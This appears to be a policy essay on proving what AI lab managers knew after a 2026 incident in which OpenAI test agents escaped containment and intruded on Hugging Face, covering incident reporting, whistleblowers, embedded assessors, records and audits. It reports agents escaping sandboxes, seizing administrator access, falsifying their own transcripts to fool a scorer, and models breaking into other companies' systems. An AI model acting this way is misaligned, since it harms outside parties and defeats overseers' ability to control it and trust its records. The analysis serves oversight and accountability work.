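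Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports a proposal to make reporting mandatory only for events with grave consequences, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses. That would spare agencies a flood of trivial reports. But everything OpenAI saw before 7 July was a near miss for other companies, so a voluntary rule would leave out the evidence that matters most. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, which seems a better way to limit the burden. A failed escape attempt could go into a quarterly summary, while a successful escape would require the full form before work resumed.

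### Two kinds of report

Most of the facts the form collects already exist in logs, emails and approvals. It cannot capture what an on-call engineer was thinking at the time, or that staff had started ignoring an alert because it went off every night. Other laboratories could learn a great deal from such admissions, but people will keep them to themselves if a prosecutor can read them.

One solution is to separate factual reports from confidential accounts. The company would have to file a factual report, which regulators, prosecutors and victims could use. Employees could send a confidential account to an independent body with no power to punish anyone. That body would remove names and publish the lessons. Its independence is the first feature to copy from NASA's reporting system for pilots, who did not trust the FAA with their confessions. Accident investigators similarly restrict the use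 of witness statements but publish factual findings.

American constitutional law already protects individuals, but not companies, against self-incrimination. The state can therefore make a company hand over damaging records. If prosecutors compel a person to testify, they cannot use the testimony, or leads derived from it, against that person.

The hard case is still an engineer's account that shows a manager knew the repairs might fail. Engineers may hesitate to write such an account if the state can use it against the manager, but a reckless manager may go free if the state can't.

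The immunity should probably cover only the person who reports, not anyone that person names. The independent body would still keep the account confidential, but the engineer could choose to give evidence, and a prosecutor could look for the same facts in the form. The form's fourth item would reveal an objection made in writing, but if the engineer objected only in conversation and preferred to stay silent, the case would be lost. That is a drawback, though without the promise of confidentiality the engineer might never have mentioned the conversation to anyone.

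The protection also needs limits that a worried employee can understand. If it excluded "reckless" conduct, as a just culture does, nobody could be sure of being protected. An exclusion for people who knowingly broke a written rule, destroyed records or lied on the form would be closer to NASA's. Under that exclusion, the on-call staff who let the June run continue could have safely explained their reasoning, provided no written rule required them to stop it.

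A company could try to hide embarrassing facts by reporting them only through the confidential channel. The law should therefore protect only the confidential account, not the facts in it. The company must still list an alert on the form even if an employee has also described it in confidence.

Arnold and Llerena warn that companies will look less carefully for problems if they must report what they find. If a duty arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no minimum assessment is required, companies have an incentive to do a poor assessment or none. No law had required Anthropic to search the records in which it found its incidents. A duty to report should therefore come with a duty to review logs at set intervals, so that a company gains nothing by leaving them unread.

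### Protecting employees who go outside the company

Immunity protects people who report their own mistakes, but employees who report someone else's decisions need protection from their employer. California's SB 53 gives that protection to relatively few of them. It forbids retaliation against a "covered employee", whom Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

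To be protected, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring might have met that test if they feared mass harm. Someone on the team that saw the message board in May might not have been protected, both because they worked in infrastructure rather than safety and because they would have been reporting what looked like a minor breach of the rules. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and restarting a risky test may not break any law.

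Tech Policy Press also criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages. An engineer who loses a well-paid job needs more than a court ruling that the dismissal was wrong.

One provision of SB 53 could help establish who knew what. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. That makes it harder for senior people to stay uninformed. But a quarter is too long, because a warning sent in late May might not have reached OpenAI's directors until August, after the restart and the intrusion.

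European law protects more people than SB 53 does. The EU's whistleblower directive, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act, covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. This matters because outside organizations do much of the testing of AI models. An engineer at Irregular, for example, could have been the first to notice that a supposedly isolated machine was connected to the internet, and SB 53 would not have protected that engineer.

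The law could fix most of this by protecting anyone who works on a model or its test environment and reports in good faith that the model has acted outside that environment. The person would not have to judge whether the escape was catastrophic or illegal. The law should also protect objections made inside the company before a restart. A written objection gives the person approving the restart a chance to reconsider, and if they go ahead, investigators can see from it what they had been told.

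## Designing audits and investigations that can establish state of mind

A written objection helps investigators only if they are allowed to look for it. When OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face intrusion, the two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. Wijk and colleagues list everything else as out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI conducted its own investigation.

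The questions limited the investigation more than the dates did. OpenAI's chosen period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the May sighting but included the 27 June advice to let the run continue and the 7 July restart. The three people who investigated could have asked who made those decisions and what they had read beforehand, but they instead talked to nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together.

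### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. On the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss signs that nobody thought to look for. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected only by whether the agent had used the main message board. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They published ten days after that visit.

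The agents had tampered with some of this evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. Subtler tampering would have been harder to spot. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the board but cannot rule it out.

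The researchers also had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had joined in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time described nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit code under an innocent description. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had been.

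They seem to have had no practical alternative. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If each had only a million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300. An inquiry into what managers knew would require much less reading. The alerts, messages and approvals behind a single restart might fill a few hundred pages, which two people can read in a week.

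### Whether the terms were acceptable

Critics object that a company under suspicion should not set the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI chose the investigators and the dates, and could redact any non-public information. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, and could not themselves take data from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI will also decide whether to invite anyone to investigate the next incident.

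Wijk and colleagues are open about most of this. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from calling in outsiders affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings and credit OpenAI with answering questions freely and inviting them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

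This is a good defence for a study of how the agents behaved, because the researchers could check the transcripts against the message board, and there would have been no independent study without OpenAI's cooperation. It would be a poor defence for an inquiry into fault, because an investigator looking for recklessness may have to ask a manager for an embarrassing email, and cannot do that properly while worrying about being invited back. Such an inquiry needs a right to the records that the company cannot withdraw, which in practice means a statute, a court order or a binding settlement.

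### Assessors inside the companies

Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outsiders longer and deeper access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. To judge how staff respond, an assessor has to see their decisions.

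Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the Japanese editor 春夏冬, describes the six METR staff as having nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

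OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman promised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

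The table compares the terms of the summer investigation with three of the newer arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days, July–August | Continuing since October | Four months | Six weeks |
| Staff | Three | Six | Six | Not announced |
| Subject | The agents' behaviour in one incident | Anthropic's risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
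| Company's control over publication | May redact anything non-public | No veto, but may redact sensitive findings | May redact confidential information and ask for delay | May redact confidential information and ask for delay |
| Access to decision records | Out of scope | Possible | Not among the announced subjects | Not among the announced subjects |

The arrangement at Anthropic is the most promising for questions about state of mind, because METR has already used its access to learn what the company believed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated that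 one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The same comparison would work for containment, where an assessor could set a lab's public assurance about its sandbox beside the internal estimate that its managers had read.

Redaction limits how much of an investigation's evidence reaches anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Concern about helping competitors should rarely apply to decision records, since a competitor gains little from learning who approved a test and which warnings that person had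 seen. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so it would not have needed that reason to withhold such records.

OpenAI's assessors are less likely to see decision records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses a model internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. All four concern models, although Apollo Research had argued in September that procedures matter as much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly disclose the limits it worked under. OpenAI's protocols also allow for discussions with employees, who might tell an assessor about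 a disputed restart.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a software flaw, because publication would help attackers, but delaying a finding about who knew what mainly gives people time to agree on an account.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to those they assess, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside. Anthropic announced its terms a month later, but they did not remove the objection about revocable authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot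 remove its supervisors.

An assessor working on a lab's premises can change what a later investigator can prove. If METR tells a manager in writing that a test environment has an open connection, the investigator can use METR's copy to show that the manager was warned. Some managers may therefore prefer assessors who examine only the models.

### Records that have to exist first

Access to a lab's records helps investigators only if the lab kept them. A year before the intrusion, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) set out what frontier developers should document, drawing on nuclear power, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. One of its four authors works at Hugging Face. Developers would record the dangerous capabilities they discover and the safety measures they take throughout development, not just at release. They would also record decisions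 that trade safety against something else, with the reasons, and prepare a plan for halting work. An independent safety board would have the power to halt work.

The nuclear example is the closest to OpenAI's case. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They therefore want documents that show people engaging with a problem. For a restart, the approver would write down what might still be wrong with the repair instead of ticking a box marked "repaired".

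Kierans and colleagues also argue that such documents already matter in court. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, which includes having a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. A court may treat voluntary guidance as evidence of reasonable care, but it is not bound by it, and the victim must still show that a plan would have prevented the harm. Kierans and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a company without such a plan has breached its duty of care and would be liable for the damage that follows.

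To establish state of mind, an auditor needs a narrower set of records than has been proposed, and needs them to exist before anything goes wrong. The most important is a risk acceptance record for every test that removes a safeguard and for every restart after a containment failure. The lab should also write its stop criteria before a run begins, because staff cannot have ignored a rule that was written afterwards. "Stop if the model behaves dangerously" is too vague. "Stop if any agent reaches an address outside the approved list, and do not resume until someone has explained how" leaves an on-call engineer much less to guess and makes it much harder for a manager to claim later to have understood it differently.

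Escalation logs should record who received each warning, who opened it and what they decided. A message in someone's inbox is weak evidence of what that person knew. The evidence is much stronger if the recipient has to choose "stop", "continue" or "pass on" and give a one-sentence reason, which takes about a minute.

All these logs must be out of the models' reach. In July the agents took over internal machines and falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a lab cannot assume that a record on its ordinary network is genuine. The lab can immediately copy each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. Each entry can also carry a digital fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. If the lab sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day, its staff cannot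 change earlier entries without detection either.

### The case for writing nothing

Lawyers already advise AI companies to keep such records for their own protection. Cohen and colleagues recommend documenting every decision about safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment the company relies on and who approved the decision. They write that a documented analysis "can be an effective defense to a recklessness theory".

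This is sound advice for a company whose analysis is sound. For others it may be expensive. Suppose a laboratory that suffers an escape could face $100 million in punitive damages. With no record of its reasoning, it has a 20% chance of having to pay. A record that reads well cuts the chance to 5%, but one showing that managers saw the danger and had no good answer raises it to 60%. The expected cost is $20 million with no record, $5 million with a good one and $60 million with a bad one. If *p* is the chance that the record will read well after an escape, writing one pays only when

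5*p* + 60(1 − *p*) < 20,

which means *p* must be above about 73%. These figures are invented, but they show why a laboratory with doubts about its own reasoning might prefer a conversation in a corridor. Hindsight makes matters worse, because a reasonable analysis reads less well once everyone knows that the model got out.

The obvious remedy is for courts to treat a missing record as evidence against the laboratory. If this doubled the lab's chance of paying damages to 40%, the lab would be better off keeping a record whenever *p* was above about 36%. The EU considered something similar in its proposed AI Liability Directive. As Kierans and colleagues describe it, a court could have ordered a developer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the developer refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The developer could have tried to rebut the presumption. The European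 Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. A presumption of carelessness seems fair where a lab had a duty to keep a record and did not. Presuming recklessness would be harder to defend, because a missing document does not show that anyone was aware of a risk, and in a criminal case the prosecution has to prove that awareness.

Kierans and colleagues prefer to reward AI developers that keep good records. Those developers would earn a federal safety certificate that caps what they must pay after an accident, much as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for the US nuclear industry. But a certified company's excellent records might show that it knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. If the cap still applied, it would protect a reckless company. If it didn't, companies with something to hide would stay out of the scheme. Removing the cap is the better choice, because outsiders would at least know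 which companies had stayed out.

A compulsory record can also become boilerplate. Lawyers could supply a paragraph stating that managers had considered all risks and found them acceptable, and staff could paste it into every approval. An auditor can detect this by comparing approvals and checking whether each one mentions the warnings the approver received that week.

### What lawyers can keep confidential

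A company that expects to be sued will usually have its lawyers direct the investigation. In the United States, confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for legal advice are privileged, so opponents cannot demand them. Courts have extended this protection to experts who help a lawyer give that advice, starting with an accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). A separate doctrine protects material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. If a laboratory's lawyers hire a security firm to find out why a model escaped, the laboratory may never have to disclose the firm's frank account of who ignored what.

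In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An engineer can refuse to repeat what she told counsel about the restart, but she must answer if asked under oath whether she warned her manager. Forwarding an existing alert or email to the lawyers does not make it privileged.

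Hiring an expert through a law firm does not always keep the expert's report from people who sue. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers hired the security company Mandiant, which already had a contract with the bank for much the same work. Capital One later shared Mandiant's report with regulators, its accountants and dozens of employees. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any lawsuit.

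Companies have learned from such rulings to keep the lawyers' report separate and show it to fewer people. An audit scheme should use the same separation to keep the facts available for disclosure. After every containment failure, the lab would commission a factual review as ordinary business, with no lawyer in charge. Its lawyers could run a separate privileged inquiry at the same time. The people who run the tests should write the risk acceptance records, because if a lawyer drafts them, the company has an argument for withholding them.

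Attorney–client privilege also complicates the use of embedded assessors. Showing a privileged document to an outsider generally ends the privilege, so a careful lawyer will keep METR or Apollo Research away from anything sensitive. Congress solved this problem for banks in 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), which lets a bank show privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar law for AI assessors would remove a good excuse for refusing access, though it would suit assessors with official duties better than those a company chooses for itself.

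### Evidence that disappears

On 3 August, two weeks after OpenAI had connected its agents to the intrusion, the attorneys general of fifteen states asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Several bear directly on state of mind. The states want everything on earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, on how the company reacted to notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves, and on any complaint or recommendation about extra safeguards, including more human monitoring. They also want to know which employees knew about these matters, and demand that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

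The attorneys general quote press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They also quote a report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The second report supports a finding of negligence but makes recklessness harder to prove, because employees who cannot keep up with their alerts may not have read a particular one.

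The letter could only ask OpenAI to preserve relevant material, though it warned of court sanctions if material was lost and a lawsuit followed. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, which orders the company to hand evidence over. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the subpoena requests all potentially relevant documents, data and information.

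In federal court, a duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a party should expect litigation, which for OpenAI was probably 20 or 21 July. If a company automatically deleted chat messages after 30 days, a message about the message board sent on 26 May would have gone on 25 June, before the restart and before anybody thought of a lawsuit. If it deleted them after 60 days, the message would have lasted until 25 July and survived longer only if someone had switched off the deletion in time. Routine deletion before the duty begins is not misconduct. Even after it begins, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them, while careless loss leads to milder measures.

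A fixed duty to keep records would avoid arguments about when a company should have expected to be sued. Five years would match the usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes. Keeping every transcript that long might be costly, but alerts, approvals and messages about containment take up little space. A year would be a reasonable minimum for transcripts, given that Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems up to three months before anyone looked.

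### Sampling decisions to continue

With these records, an auditor could examine how a lab behaves when it has a warning in front of it. The most revealing decisions are those in which staff received an alert and let the work go on. An audit might run like this:

1. The auditor takes the list of alerts from the detection systems themselves. Incident tickets are not enough, because nobody opens a ticket for a warning they dismissed.
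2. The auditor draws 100 alerts at random and looks for a recorded decision on each, much as Wijk and colleagues traced messages back to agents.
3. The auditor reads every decision to continue after a suspected escape, every restart after a containment failure, and a random sample of the rest.
4. For each decision, the auditor assembles only what the person who made it had received by then. Reviewers who do not know the outcome judge whether continuing was reasonable.
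5. The auditor interviews the person, after the documents have been secured.

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,600 decisions to continue in a quarter, and 40 of them follow a suspected escape or a containment failure. The auditor reads all 40. In 31 of the other 1,560, or 2%, somebody saw a serious danger and carried on without a good reason. A random sample of 60 of these 1,560 decisions has about a 71% chance of including at least one of the 31, and a sample of 150 has about a 96% chance. But a sample of 150 has less than a 10% chance of including any particular decision, so the auditor must not rely on random sampling to find a restart like that of 7 July.

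If the auditor reads 150 ordinary decisions and finds nothing wrong, about 2% of all ordinary decisions, or some 30, could still be bad. Likewise, if 8 of the 100 alerts in the records test have no recorded decision, the share for the whole laboratory is probably between 4% and 15%. The auditor should also check some events that never raised an alert, because OpenAI found in September that its monitor had underrated several of them.

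What the auditor finds in a file will usually fit one of these descriptions:

| What the file contains | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| No reason for continuing | Poor control, but nothing yet about awareness | Who was on duty and which messages they opened |
| A reason, but the earlier warnings never reached the person | Negligence, probably in how the lab passes on warnings | Who held the warnings and why they stopped there |
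| The warnings, and a mistaken belief that a repair had worked | Probably negligence | Whether anyone had tested the repair or questioned it |
| The remaining risk, accepted for a stated reason | Knowing acceptance | Whether the reason justified the risk to outsiders |
| A stop rule that the person knew applied and ignored | A violation, and perhaps recklessness | Whether the person also saw the danger |

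The 27 June alert would have been among the 40 that the auditor reads in full, because responders had traced scanning of the internal network to a hacking test. But the quarter ended on 30 June, and an audit that began only two weeks later would have been too late to affect the restart of testing on 7 July. An embedded assessor who reviewed each decision about such an alert within a week would have reached this one by 4 July. The assessor could have asked why the run had continued and sent the answer to whoever was going to approve the next run.
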